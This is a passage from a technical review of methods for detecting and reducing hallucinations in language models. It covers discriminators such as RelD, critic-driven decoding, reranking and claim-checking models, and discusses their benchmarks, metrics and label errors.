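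The "human score" adds little information either. Between 67 and 96 per cent of answers in each collection are "ambiguous", because an answer that differed from the reference counted as unreliable only if its goodness rating was also low, and the ratings were almost never low. In SQuAD, 99.5 per cent of answers received a high rating, although a third had low similarity to the reference. In every collection, the share of "unreliable" answers is within a quarter of a percentage point of the share whose model rating was low or medium (17.2 and 17.3 per cent in QuAC, for example). The human score therefore seems largely to repeat the model's rating, and the volunteers' 9,000 judgments are much better evidence of what people think.

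Answer length could be another shortcut, because extra words tend to reduce overlap with a short reference. *The Illusion of Progress* found that simple rules based on length often matched more complex detectors. Chen and colleagues did not compare RelD with such a rule.

### Long contexts and a short input

When the language models answered questions about long texts, they received up to 4,000 tokens at a time. RelD's input was limited to 128 tokens for the question, context and answer together. A short SQuAD paragraph might mostly fit within that limit, but for a long news article RelD would usually have had to judge the answer without the sentence that supports or contradicts it.

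Chen and colleagues give two examples of RelD's errors. It rejected a correct answer when asked which Apollo mission took Armstrong and Aldrin to the Moon. It also accepted an answer that gave three possible phone numbers for a company's customer service, although the reference contained only one of them.

A classifier can score highly without using the context. When Chundru and Biswas removed the context from their test data without retraining their classifier, F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.73 for summaries but only from 0.97 to 0.96 for question answering. They suggest that the false answers contained implausible names and numbers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu give a less favourable explanation for high scores on the same collection, HaluEval. ChatGPT wrote the collection's false answers on request, and a simple comparison of word frequencies separated them from the correct answers with an AUC of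 0.98, without any information about what a model knew.

Later encoders accept much longer inputs. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025) describes detectors that take up to 8,192 tokens of context, question and answer combined, and mark the unsupported words. These detectors are closer to checkers trained on pairs of documents and claims.

### Detection without a test of reduction

Chen and colleagues tested RelD only as a detector. It scored existing answers, and they did not use its scores to block an answer, ask for another or train a generator. They left reducing hallucination to future work. They also did not report precision and recall, which would allow readers to estimate what a filter based on RelD would let through.

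Chundru and Biswas tried to reduce hallucination by training a small generator, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 21,000 pairs of faithful and hallucinated answers to favour the faithful ones. Their detector flagged 85.5 per cent of the generator's answers before training and 37.7 per cent afterwards. However, the detector and the generator both learned from HaluEval, so the generator may partly have learned to avoid the style the detector associates with false answers. Chundru and Biswas acknowledge the overlap, and no human checked whether the new answers were true.

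### Discriminators of this kind on newer models

A discriminator that reads only text can score the answers of any model, including one whose developer keeps its internal workings secret. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of detection methods, names this portability as the main advantage of such detectors. They may still work better on some models than on others.

The closest recent test is *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026), a contest for detectors of hallucinated answers in Arabic. It supplied 4,705 training answers from models that included OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. Most entrants trained encoders that read only the question and the answer, and the rules forbade searching for documents. The winning system had an AUC of 0.941 on the development data but 0.772 in the final test, which consisted entirely of questions known to provoke hallucinations. Entries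 based on larger text-generating models did worse than the encoders, at 0.66 or less.

A second test used answers from two models that were absent from the training data. The best AUC was 0.767, and the winner of the first test scored 0.745. That system lost about 3 points on unfamiliar models, compared with 17 points when the questions became harder. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) found a similar pattern with a different type of detector. Its AUC fell from 0.840 to 0.808 on models left out of training, of which GPT-4 was the hardest. It fell further, to 0.744 or 0.634, when the researchers trained the detector on one dataset and tested it on another.

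Detectors that read a model's internal signals can transfer less well to other models. In a pilot study, *CHORD* (2026) trained three such detectors on one model, where they worked well, but they were close to chance when applied directly to another model's internal signals. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports much better transfer, but there the detector's own model read the other model's text, so the detector still received the kind of signals it was trained on.

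In that study, every detector did worse on text from larger models than from smaller ones. The researchers suggest that a larger model may generate correct facts that a smaller detector has not learned and therefore cannot verify. A small encoder such as RelD would have the same problem if it had to classify a current model's answers without a reference document.

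## Critic-driven decoding, which checks each word as it is written

RelD scores an answer only after the generator has finished it. Lango and Dušek (2023), in *Critic-Driven Decoding for Mitigating Hallucinations in Data-to-text Generation*, used a discriminator, which they call a critic, to influence the choice of each word as the generator writes. The critic works with an existing generator without retraining it.

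The generator turns structured data into text. The data consist of triples, each with a subject, a property and a value, such as "A-Rosa Luna | length | 125800.0 (millimetres)". A second triple lists MTU Friedrichshafen as the ship's power source. A good text would mention the engine and give the length as 125.8 metres. The critic receives the triples and the text so far, so it judges whether the text is faithful to the data, not whether it is true in general.

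### The rule for choosing a word

Let x be the data, t the text so far, w a candidate for the next word, and c the event that the text agrees with the data. An ordinary generator supplies P(w given t, x). Lango and Dušek want the probability of w on the condition that the text agrees with the data, which follows from Bayes' theorem:

P(w given t, x, c) = P(c given t, w, x) × P(w given t, x) ÷ P(c given t, x)

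The last term does not contain w, so it is the same for every candidate word and the program can ignore it when comparing them. The program then scores each word by multiplying the generator's probability for it by the critic's probability that the text including that word agrees with the data.

In practice the researchers add a weight, λ, and work with logarithms:

score = ln P(w given t, x) + λ · ln P(c given t, w, x)

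With λ = 0 the critic has no influence, and λ = 1 gives the rule from Bayes' theorem. A weight of 1 would be sufficient if both models' probabilities were exact. The table shows two candidates for the engine's maker, with invented probabilities.

| Candidate | Generator | Critic | Product (λ = 1) | Weighted product (λ = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Volvo" | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| "MTU" | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.29 |

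The generator alone would write "Volvo". At full weight (λ = 1), the critic changes that choice, but at λ = 0.25 the system still writes "Volvo", and the critic would have to score the word below about 0.12 to change it. Lango and Dušek used 0.25 for one dataset and 1 for the other.

The critic examines only the generator's five most probable candidates to save time, so it cannot introduce a correct word that the generator ranks sixth or lower. But raising the limit to 15 made little difference.

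### Making wrong texts from correct ones

The critic's positive examples are the first word, the first two words, and so on, of each reference text in the generator's training data. The dataset contains no wrong texts to use as negative examples, so Lango and Dušek made them in five ways and trained a separate critic on each set.

| Critic | How the researchers made negative examples | Example |
|---|---|---|
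| Base | Replace the last word of a correct opening with a random word from another text | "The A-Rosa operated" |
| Base with full sentences | Put a random word or sentence into the reference text and use every opening from that point on | "The Cruises Luna is" |
| Vanilla LM | Add one of the five likeliest next words according to a language model that has not seen the data | "The A-Rosa Luna powers" |
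| Fine-tuned LM | Do the same with the generator, which has seen the data | "The A-Rosa Luna is supplied" |
| Fine-tuned LM with full sentences | Let the generator write a whole text and use every opening from its first departure from the reference | "The A-Rosa Luna is 125.8m long" |

The last example is true and counts as negative only because the reference text mentions the engine first. A critic trained on such examples learns to reject some correct wording, which may be why the two fine-tuned versions helped least. All five critics were at least 92 per cent accurate at recognising the kind of artificial error they were trained on, so this accuracy did not predict which critics would be useful.

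### Effects on hallucination and wording

The researchers generated text with BART-base, a small language model they had trained on WebNLG, a collection of triples and matching texts. They also tested the method on OpenDialKG, which contains dialogues with triples for each utterance. They measured agreement with the data using an automatic entailment check, in which another model judges whether one text follows from another. People also checked 100 WebNLG texts from each system for major hallucinations, meaning unsupported facts.

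| Critic | WebNLG: BLEU | WebNLG: passed entailment check | WebNLG: major hallucinations found by people | OpenDialKG: BLEU | OpenDialKG: passed entailment check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1 | 84.1% | 40% | 11.7 | 74.8% |
| Base | 45.5 | 85.5% | 30% | 9.7 | 79.6% |
| Base with full sentences | 44.9 | 86.8% | 29% | 11.9 | 75.4% |
| Vanilla LM | 45.4 | 85.9% | 29% | 10.4 | 71.3% |
| Fine-tuned LM | 45.4 | 83.4% | 37% | 10.8 | 73.9% |
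| Fine-tuned LM with full sentences | 45.6 | 83.9% | 37% | 11.4 | 71.2% |

Three critics cut major hallucinations on WebNLG by about a quarter. For inputs with five or more triples, the base critic reduced the rate by 20 percentage points. A difference of 10 texts in 100 could partly be due to chance, but the "full sentences" and "vanilla" critics made statistically significant gains on the entailment check, which covered the whole test set. The critics also helped on the roughly 46 per cent of test items whose subject categories were absent from the training data.

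BLEU scores, which measure word overlap, hardly changed on WebNLG. Annotators found awkward or ungrammatical wording in 20 per cent of the ordinary texts, 17 per cent of those from the base critic and 11 per cent of those from the version with full sentences. However, these figures are weak evidence of better fluency, because when a second annotator re-marked 60 texts, agreement on wording was barely above chance (a kappa of 0.07, against 0.68 for major hallucinations). Omissions fell from 25 to 20 per cent with the base critic but rose to 27 per cent with the full-sentence version.

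Results on OpenDialKG were less consistent. The base critic raised agreement with the data by almost 5 points but lowered BLEU from 11.7 to 9.7. Lango and Dušek saw no loss of quality when they read the outputs, though they report no human ratings for this dataset. The "vanilla" critic, one of the best on WebNLG, reduced agreement with the data. A developer would therefore have to test the critic again for each new kind of text.

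### Judging an unfinished sentence

The critic was unreliable on the first few tokens, when there was little text to judge. Lango and Dušek therefore increased its weight from one fifth of λ at the first token to the full λ at the fifth token.

A more basic difficulty is defining when a fragment is correct. Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixNLI*, count a fragment as supported if some sensible continuation would turn it into a text that the document supports. If the document says the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889, then "The Eiffel Tower opened in" is supported, but "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899" is not, because no sensible continuation would make it agree with the document.

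Training labels should follow the same logic. FUDGE, a 2021 method that used Bayes' rule to control features such as formality, cut finished texts at random points and gave each fragment the label of the whole text, so the correct opening of a faulty text counted as a negative example. *KCTS* (Choi, Fang and colleagues, 2023) instead labelled each token positive until the first hallucinated one and negative from there on. It compared the two kinds of critic on dialogues based on Wikipedia passages, using the same rule for choosing words. An automatic score for agreement with the passage was 75.7 without a critic, 83.5 with FUDGE's labels and 87.9 with those of *KCTS*.

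Harary and colleagues' critic, MiniTruePrefixes, is a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters. They trained it on summaries in which GPT-4 had marked the first unsupported phrase, and on others to which GPT-4 had deliberately added subtle errors. They tested it on fragments of summaries from RAGTruth, where people had marked the errors. Its F1 for unsupported fragments was 47.6 per cent, compared with 27.5 per cent for the same model before training on fragments. In the first third of a sentence, the figures were 27.0 and 4.9 per cent. These scores are low partly because only about 8 per cent of the fragments were unsupported, which makes high precision difficult.

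The researchers also examined 60 of the critic's mistakes by hand and attributed only five to missing context. Most were ordinary errors of judgment, such as accepting a claim because it shared many words with the document. For instance, an earlier version of the critic accepted a statement that three women had been charged with trying to join ISIS, when the article reported that charge against only one of them.

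### Results with newer language models

MiniTruePrefixes steers generators from Meta's Llama 3 family and from OLMo, a family of open models. Its rule differs from Lango and Dušek's because it only penalises. If the critic gives a candidate a probability p below 0.5, the program adjusts the candidate's logit, the raw score from which the generator calculates its probability:

new logit = old logit + λ · ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

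Candidates that the critic scores above 0.5 keep their original scores. When Harary and colleagues also rewarded well-supported candidates, the summaries became visibly worse. With their weight of 5, a critic score of 0.2 divides a word's relative probability by 4⁵, or 1,024. Under this rule, "Volvo" would have almost no chance against "MTU".

They generated summaries of 2,500 news articles from each of two collections, XSum and CNN/DM. The table gives the percentage of summary sentences that a separate, larger checker classified as supported by the article.

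| Generator | XSum, without and with the critic | CNN/DM, without and with the critic | Seconds per XSum summary, without and with the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 66.7, 74.8 | 71.7, 79.2 | 1.7, 4.8 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 76.2, 82.4 | 80.1, 85.8 | 3.1, 5.4 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 81.5, 87.0 | 87.9, 90.8 | 5.3, 7.2 |
| OLMo, 1 billion | 68.3, 76.1 | 72.2, 78.7 | 2.7, 6.6 |
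| OLMo, 7 billion | 85.2, 87.5 | 87.9, 90.3 | 7.4, 10.6 |

On XSum, the 3-billion-parameter model with the critic did slightly better than the 8-billion-parameter model without it, in about the same time and with half the memory. The critic had to be trained on fragments. Steering the 8-billion-parameter model with a version trained only on complete texts reduced support on XSum to 79.7 per cent, below the result with no critic.

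An automatic fluency score stayed the same for the 8-billion-parameter model and dropped from 91.4 to 89.6 for the smallest Llama on XSum. Overlap with the reference summaries also fell slightly on XSum, but that is weak evidence that the summaries got worse, because earlier research found that over 70 per cent of those references contain claims the articles do not support.

People did not rate the summaries, although one published example suggests that human ratings were needed. An ordinary summary stated that the footballer Pidgeley "currently plays for Forest Green", which Harary and colleagues call a hallucination, but the article says he was about to make his debut for Rovers, Forest Green's team. The steered summary omits this and calls him a Leatherhead player, although Leatherhead was his previous club.

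Steering can also work in models that do not write from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with blanks and fills them in over several rounds, in any order. *Token Commitment as a Control Surface for Steering Masked Diffusion Generation* (2026) describes a way to choose that order to raise an entailment score. For dialogue summaries by Dream-7B, the average probability of entailment rose from 0.337 to 0.597. This gain in faithfulness came with a clear loss of fluency, as perplexity, which is higher for less natural text, rose from 22.40 to 27.35.

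### The cost of checking during writing

A critic that examines five candidates for every token makes 500 judgments in a 100-token text. Harary and colleagues' critic examined about six candidates at a time on average, which takes roughly seven times as much computation as generating text without a critic when the critic and generator are the same size. The measured slowdown was smaller, at most 2.9 times for the smallest Llama model and 1.4 times for the largest, because the program stores the critic's computation on the shared text and processes the candidates together.

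An older method called lookahead is much slower. For every candidate word, the generator drafts the rest of the summary, and an ordinary entailment model scores the result. With the smallest Llama, lookahead took 114 seconds per XSum summary, compared with 4.8 for the fragment critic, and 70.9 per cent of its sentences were supported, compared with 74.8. Lookahead may do worse partly because a good word gets a low score if the draft goes wrong later.

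Checking less often can save time. Choi and colleagues applied a slower version of their method, which simulates several continuations before choosing a token, to only the first five tokens and left the rest unsteered. The agreement score still rose from 75.7 to 85.9, compared with 91.8 when they steered the first 32 tokens. *Monitoring Decoding* (2025) describes a system that checks the text after every few tokens and rewrites suspicious ones. In *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (2026), a verifier for image descriptions runs only after the generator names an object. If it rejects the object, the program goes back to that word, bans it and its synonyms, and rewrites the text from there.

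A critic can also reuse the generator's calculations by reading its internal states instead of processing the text separately. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) uses a small verifier of this kind for unsafe content. For hallucinations, the probes in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* found about two-thirds of invented names and other entities while wrongly flagging 10 per cent of correct ones. A critic with that error rate would interfere with many correct words in a long answer.

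A developer may be able to detect an error in a model's internal states without being able to correct it there. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) tested whether pushing those states in the direction a probe associates with truth would produce factual answers. The method failed in all seven models tested, which had between 117 million and 7 billion parameters. Critic-driven decoding leaves the internal states alone and chooses among words to which the generator already assigns high probability.

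### Choosing between complete answers

A simpler method, called reranking or best-of-n, has the generator write several full answers and keeps the one the discriminator scores highest. *HalluCounter* (2025) uses a trained classifier in this way. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini wrote ten new solutions to each maths problem it had first got wrong. The most common answer was right in 25.8 per cent of cases, and the solution with the lowest average error score from a trained detector was right in 31.8 per cent.

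Reranking avoids having to judge unfinished sentences. It also works with chatbots that return only text, whereas critic-driven decoding needs the generator's probabilities, which many companies do not release. But reranking discards good sentences along with bad ones, because it accepts or rejects each answer as a whole. Suppose that an answer has five sentences, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of being correct, and that the discriminator never errs. If the system generates five complete answers, the chance that at least one is free of errors is about 86 per cent. If it instead generates five versions of each sentence and picks a correct one before moving on, its chance of producing an answer free of errors is 99.8 per cent, with the same amount of generated text.

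In *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding*, Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) found this advantage in models that describe images. They trained their discriminator on pairs of descriptions, one with fewer hallucinations than the other. Choosing among five versions of each sentence produced fewer invented objects than choosing among 30 complete descriptions. They score whole sentences because an incomplete word can lower the score of a good fragment.

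With 30 versions of each sentence, the share of mentioned objects that were not in the image fell from 15.1 to 4.5 per cent for LLaVA-1.5, an older model. However, LLaVA-1.5's descriptions covered 76.0 per cent of the objects that were in the image, down from 81.3, and took 14.8 seconds instead of 1.4. Llama-3.2-Vision, whose training had already targeted such errors, improved only from 5.8 to 4.4 per cent.

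Mañas and colleagues recovered some of the lost detail by adding a second score for the number of real objects mentioned. When the two scores had equal weight, LLaVA's descriptions covered 78.6 per cent of the objects, and 5.3 per cent of the objects they mentioned were invented. When only the second score counted, coverage rose to 85.2 per cent, but the share of invented objects rose to 24.2 per cent, well above the rate without any discriminator.

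## Checkers that compare a claim with a document

Harary and colleagues measured the faithfulness of their steered summaries with a checker that decided whether the article supported each finished sentence. *FactCG* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts a claim as supported if an ordinary reader would agree that it is true according to the document. A claim fails if the document contradicts it, and also if the document does not mention it, even when the claim is true. Most checkers label both kinds of failure "unsupported".

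### One answer with five claims

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, follow an answer about a subscription service through the whole process. A search has returned four sentences from the company's rules, which amount to the following:

1. Only the free-trial plan qualifies for a promotional extension.
2. Only new users qualify, and they must verify their identity first.
3. The free trial lasts 14 days.
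4. Users who qualify may ask for one extension of seven days.

A user asks about the rules for the free trial, and the chatbot replies with one long sentence. A language model first splits the reply into claims that make sense on their own, keeping every number and negation. The model does not see the company's rules at this stage, so it cannot adjust the claims to fit them.

The system then divides the rules into overlapping passages of two sentences and judges each claim against each passage. Finally, it judges each claim against all four sentences together.

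| Claim in the reply | Sentences 1–2 | Sentences 2–3 | Sentences 3–4 | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy covers all users | Contradicted | Contradicted | Not mentioned | Contradicted |
| Users need no verification | Contradicted | Contradicted | Not mentioned | Contradicted |
| The trial lasts 14 days | Not mentioned | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Verified new users can get one 7-day extension | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Supported |
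| The trial includes priority email support | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Checking the claim about the extension requires sentences 1, 2 and 4, and no short passage contains all three. Short passages make contradictions easier to spot, but they can separate evidence that has to be read together.

The system marks the whole reply as hallucinated if any claim fails. It also reports which words failed and which sentences contradict them. A filter could then block the reply, or delete the three failed claims and deliver the other two, which correctly state the length of the trial and the terms of the extension.

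If a reply is flagged whenever the checker rejects any one of its claims, false alarms become more likely as the number of claims grows. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 5 per cent of supported claims and its errors are independent. It would then flag about 40 per cent of replies with ten claims, all supported.

Yu and colleagues use a general language model as the judge. A small trained checker can do the same job at a much lower cost, which matters because the number of judgments grows quickly. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of biographies of 110 to 150 words, each containing 26 to 41 separate facts. Comparing every fact with five documents takes 130 to 205 judgments per biography.

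Researchers disagree about whether splitting text into separate claims is worth the cost. Tang and colleagues found that it changed GPT-4's score by only 0.3 points and lowered their own best checker's score by 1.4, while multiplying the cost by two to four. In Yu and colleagues' *RT4CHART*, by contrast, checking separate claims against short passages accounted for most of the improvement over other methods. The results may differ because Tang and colleagues judged single sentences, which typically contained two to four facts, whereas Yu and colleagues judged whole answers.

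### The two main test sets

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains 17,790 answers that six language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, wrote from documents supplied to them. The 2,965 tasks involved answering everyday questions from web passages, describing a restaurant or bar from structured data and reviews, and summarising news.

Two people independently marked the hallucinated words in each answer, and a third reviewed the answer if their markings differed considerably. In one case, the source recommended 3D ultrasound scans between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy, with the best pictures between weeks 24 and 30. The answer gave weeks 20 to 32 as the time for the best pictures, so the annotators marked that phrase as a conflict. They also marked true information that the source did not contain, with an extra label so that other researchers could treat it differently.

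Overall, 43 per cent of the answers contained a hallucination. The share was 69 per cent for descriptions from structured data and about 30 per cent for the other two tasks. According to *CORTEX* (2026), a later study of detection, there is no other known public test set for retrieval-augmented generation in which people marked hallucinations as precisely.

LLM-AggreFact tests whether a checker works on many kinds of text. Tang and colleagues assembled it from ten existing datasets, and later versions add RAGTruth as the eleventh. Each item consists of a document, a claim (usually one sentence) and a human verdict on whether the document supports the claim. The sources of the claims include news summaries, summaries of meetings and interviews, search engine responses, answers to experts' questions and Wikipedia articles. Language models wrote nearly all of the claims, and nobody inserted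 errors on purpose.

### Balanced accuracy and macro-F1

Most results on LLM-AggreFact use balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims that the checker flags and the share of supported claims that it passes. A checker that guesses at random or passes every claim scores 50 per cent. Some newer studies instead use macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the "unsupported" and "supported" classes.

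*HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) reports counts that show how much the measures can differ. On the RAGTruth part of LLM-AggreFact, its checker flagged 984 of 1,266 unsupported claims and passed 13,649 of 15,045 supported ones. The middle column below is calculated from these counts. The last column assumes the same error rates on a set with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims.

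| Measure | RAGTruth, 8% unsupported | Equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims flagged (recall) | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| Supported claims passed | 90.7% | 90.7% |
| Flagged claims that are unsupported (precision) | 41.3% | 89.3% |
| Balanced accuracy | 84.2% | 84.2% |
| Macro-F1 | 74.1% | 84.2% |

Balanced accuracy does not depend on the base rate, so it is useful for comparing checkers across datasets. But a company that relied on it might not expect nearly six in ten flagged claims to be correct. Macro-F1 partly reflects this problem because F1 includes precision. Comparing balanced accuracy from one study with macro-F1 from another therefore cannot show which checker is better.

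### Using a detector to choose an answer

Niu and colleagues also tested whether a detector can reduce the number of hallucinations that users receive. They trained Llama-2-13B to mark hallucinated words in RAGTruth answers. At detecting which answers contained hallucinations, its F1 was 78.7 per cent, compared with 63.4 per cent for GPT-4-turbo with written instructions. GPT-4-turbo found almost every hallucinated answer, but more than half of the answers it flagged contained no hallucinations.

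They then took answers to 450 test questions from two models with similar hallucination rates and used the detector to choose one answer from each pair.

| Models that wrote the answers | Rule for choosing | Questions answered | Chosen answers with hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B | Random | 450 | 52.4% |
| | Fewer flagged passages | 450 | 41.1% |
| | No flagged passages | 328 | 19.3% |
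| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Random | 450 | 9.8% |
| | Fewer flagged passages | 450 | 5.6% |
| | No flagged passages | 448 | 4.8% |

For the two weaker models, the strict rule cut the number of hallucinated answers from about 236 to 63 but left 122 questions unanswered. The milder rule left no question unanswered but removed only about a fifth of the hallucinated answers. With the GPT models, the strict rule left almost no questions unanswered, because at least one of the two answers nearly always passed.

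This is direct evidence that a detector can reduce hallucination in the answers readers receive, because people had marked the errors. However, the detector was trained on the same six models and the same kinds of task it was tested on, so it might do less well on answers from a different chatbot.

### Training on documents with something missing

Most checkers learn from synthetic examples instead of human labels. The hard part is making unsupported claims that are not obviously wrong. Tang and colleagues made such claims for MiniCheck by altering the document instead of the claim.

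One of their methods starts from a claim written by a person:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all of these sentences. The claim and this document form a positive example.
4. GPT-4 writes the document again without one of the sentences. If a further check confirms that the fact no longer follows, the claim and the new document form a negative example.

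Suppose the claim is that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889, and the document supports it with two sentences. One states that the tower opened in the year of a Paris world's fair, and the other that this fair took place in 1889. If either sentence is removed, the document no longer gives the opening year, although it still covers the same subject and shares many words with the claim. A checker that only counted shared words would fail on such pairs of document and claim.

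The other method starts from real documents. GPT-4 summarises part of a document in one sentence, the program deletes the original sentences one at a time, and GPT-4 checks whether the remaining text still supports the summary. The two methods produced 14,000 examples, and Tang and colleagues added 21,000 from ANLI, an existing collection in which people wrote claims to mislead a model. The best version of MiniCheck had 770 million parameters and a balanced accuracy of 74.7 per cent on LLM-AggreFact's original ten tasks, close to GPT-4's 75.3. Running it on the 13,000 test items cost 24 cents, compared with $107 for GPT-4.

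Lei and colleagues, at Microsoft, suspected that these synthetic claims were too simple. They counted how many connected facts a reader needs to verify a claim. For example, verifying that the company that built the Eiffel Tower also built a bridge in Porto takes two facts, that the company built the tower and that it built the bridge. One fact was enough for 71 per cent of MiniCheck's claims made from real documents, but for only 43 to 51 per cent of the supported claims in RAGTruth.

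To train its checker, FactCG used GPT-4o to turn each document into a network of people, places and things, with a short description of each connection. The model then wrote claims that each covered a selected chain of three or four connections. To make a negative example, FactCG removed one connection from the document. The label therefore comes from the construction and not from a language model's verdict, though an imperfect deletion could still make it wrong. FactCG added these examples, and others made from existing collections of multi-step questions, to MiniCheck's training data.

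The best version of FactCG has 435 million parameters and reached a balanced accuracy of 77.2 per cent on eleven tasks, compared with 75.9 for GPT-4o. FactCG had an advantage in this comparison because Lei and colleagues used separate validation data to choose the best threshold for each task. A fairer comparison is with a MiniCheck model of the same type, which scored 74.1 when its thresholds were tuned in the same way.

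The FactCG paper also tested whether checkers combine facts, by taking Wikipedia claims that need evidence from several sentences and deleting part of that evidence. A checker that connects the facts should accept the claim with the full document and reject it after the deletion. Of the claims FactCG accepted with the full document, it rejected only 45 per cent after the deletion. The comparable MiniCheck model rejected 38 per cent. Both checkers therefore often accept a claim without the evidence that would justify it, which an ordinary accuracy score doesn't show.

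### Learning from a larger model's explanations

A bare verdict gives a reader little help in finding an error. Newer checkers also write an explanation, which they learn from larger models.

Bergeron and colleagues developed HalluGuard for banks and other regulated companies, which may need to justify decisions and keep documents on their own computers. They had Llama-3.3-70B rewrite 86,024 web pages in 18 styles and write one claim for each. The page supported half of the claims, a quarter contradicted it, and a quarter added information it didn't contain. Two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, then judged every claim and explained their verdicts.

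The researchers treated the larger model's response as the better one. They discarded a pair if the larger model's verdict did not match the intended label, or if two other models did not both prefer its response. They used the remaining 75,360 pairs to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to favour the better response. Its balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact rose from 73.8 to 75.7 per cent, compared with 77.6 for the 32-billion-parameter model that supplied the explanations. When HalluGuard had to answer without writing out its reasoning first, it scored 67.6.

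In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) started with FactCG's 52,000 training examples and had DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, explain its verdicts on them. They kept an explanation only if the verdict was right and the explanation made a smaller model more confident in it. They also checked that each example helped with a varied set of other cases. These checks left 28,000 examples.

FaithLens, which is based on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, was then trained with reinforcement learning. It earned one point for a correct verdict, one for the correct format, and one if its explanation led an ordinary copy of Llama to the correct verdict. An explanation that only stated the verdict might also earn the third point, so the reward does not guarantee a useful explanation. However, when people compared explanations for 120 cases, they found FaithLens's more informative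 than GPT-4o's in 47 per cent and less informative in 12 per cent. GPT-4o's explanations were slightly easier to read.

Removing the data filter lowered FaithLens's macro-F1 from 86.4 to 81.2 per cent, even though it nearly doubled the number of training examples. Skipping reinforcement learning lowered the score to 82.6 per cent.

### Wrong and ambiguous labels

All these scores depend on the human verdicts in the test sets being right. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, examined 1,749 items from 14 test sets, including the 11 in LLM-AggreFact. They had already removed statements that nobody could verify, such as those containing an unexplained "this".

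Four large language models judged every item. If at least one model disagreed with the human label and three automatic judges found that model's reasoning sound, two of the researchers examined the item. Of the 344 items they examined, 117 had the wrong label and 159 were ambiguous, together about 16 per cent of the full 1,749. The models were wrong about the remaining 68. One ambiguous item used the names "United" and "Red Devils". A football fan would know that both names refer to the same club, but another reader might not.

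These corrections changed the ranking of the checkers. A 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth, while OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. The selection method may have contributed to this change, because an ambiguous item could be removed only if a large model disagreed with its label. The removals therefore tended to eliminate items that had counted as errors for large models. Seo and colleagues left the four models used for the selection out of the ranking, but other large models may make similar judgments.

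They also warn against applying the 16 per cent to the full test sets, because they filtered and sampled the items first. Si and colleagues nevertheless cite the two percentages behind that figure as error rates for the original LLM-AggreFact and HoVer, a collection of multi-step claims.

RAGTruth has a different problem because its annotators missed many hallucinations. One team re-examined 408 of the answers and raised the count of marked passages from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues later relabelled 2,675 answers and found 1.68 times as many cases as the original annotators. Under the old labels, a checker that correctly found one of these missed errors would have been scored as raising a false alarm. The new labels also have a weakness, because two of the researchers who built RT4CHART made them and then used them to test it.

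Careful training of annotators does not fully solve this. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), annotators who had completed two rounds of training were right about 77 per cent of the time individually and 89 per cent when two of them agreed. Differences of one or two points between checkers are therefore hard to interpret.

### Small checkers and large models

The table shows each checker's main result beside a large model's result from the same study. Only scores in the same row are comparable.

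| Checker | Parameters | Training examples | Score | Large model's score | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, 2024 | 770 million | 35,000 | 74.7 | GPT-4: 75.3 | Balanced accuracy, 10 tasks |
| FactCG, 2025 | 435 million | 52,000 | 77.2 | GPT-4o: 75.9 | Balanced accuracy, 11 tasks |
| HalluGuard, 2025 | 4 billion | 75,360 | 75.7 | GPT-4o: 75.9 | Balanced accuracy, 11 tasks |
| ClearCheck, 2025 | 8 billion | 82,000 | 83.8 | o1: 88.7 | Macro-F1, 14 tasks |
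| FaithLens, 2025 | 8 billion | 28,000 | 86.4 | GPT-5.2: 86.1 | Macro-F1, 12 tasks |

Seo and colleagues built ClearCheck because small checkers did badly on claims that require several steps of reasoning. They combined facts from different Wikipedia pages into single claims, and made negative examples by removing some of the pages or changing a detail. Adding 25,000 such claims to 57,000 ANLI examples raised macro-F1 from 75.6 to 81.0 per cent on HoVer, and from 58.5 to 66.0 on CoverBench, which includes financial tables and other structured data. The o1 model still scored highest on both, with 85.3 and 75.1.

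Part of o1's lead came from the nine worked examples in its prompt. Without them, its overall score fell from 88.7 to 85.4. Nearly all the large models in the study improved when given examples, but earlier comparisons with small checkers had usually left examples out.

The choice of prompt may also affect FaithLens's narrow lead over GPT-5.2. Si and colleagues tested FaithLens on the cleaned data from Seo and colleagues, and MiniCheck scored 74.9 on HoVer in both studies. But o1 scored 79.9 in the FaithLens study, over five points below its score with worked examples. FaithLens scored 82.9, which is higher than o1's score in the same study but lower than o1's score with examples. GPT-5.2 might also have done better with examples.

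The difference in cost is much clearer. Judging about 1,200 items cost 10 cents with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2. At the end of 2025, a good small checker could roughly match a leading general model on these tests for less than a hundredth of the price. Developers have since released stronger general models, so small checkers may no longer match the best ones in late 2026.

### Medical answers with and without the source

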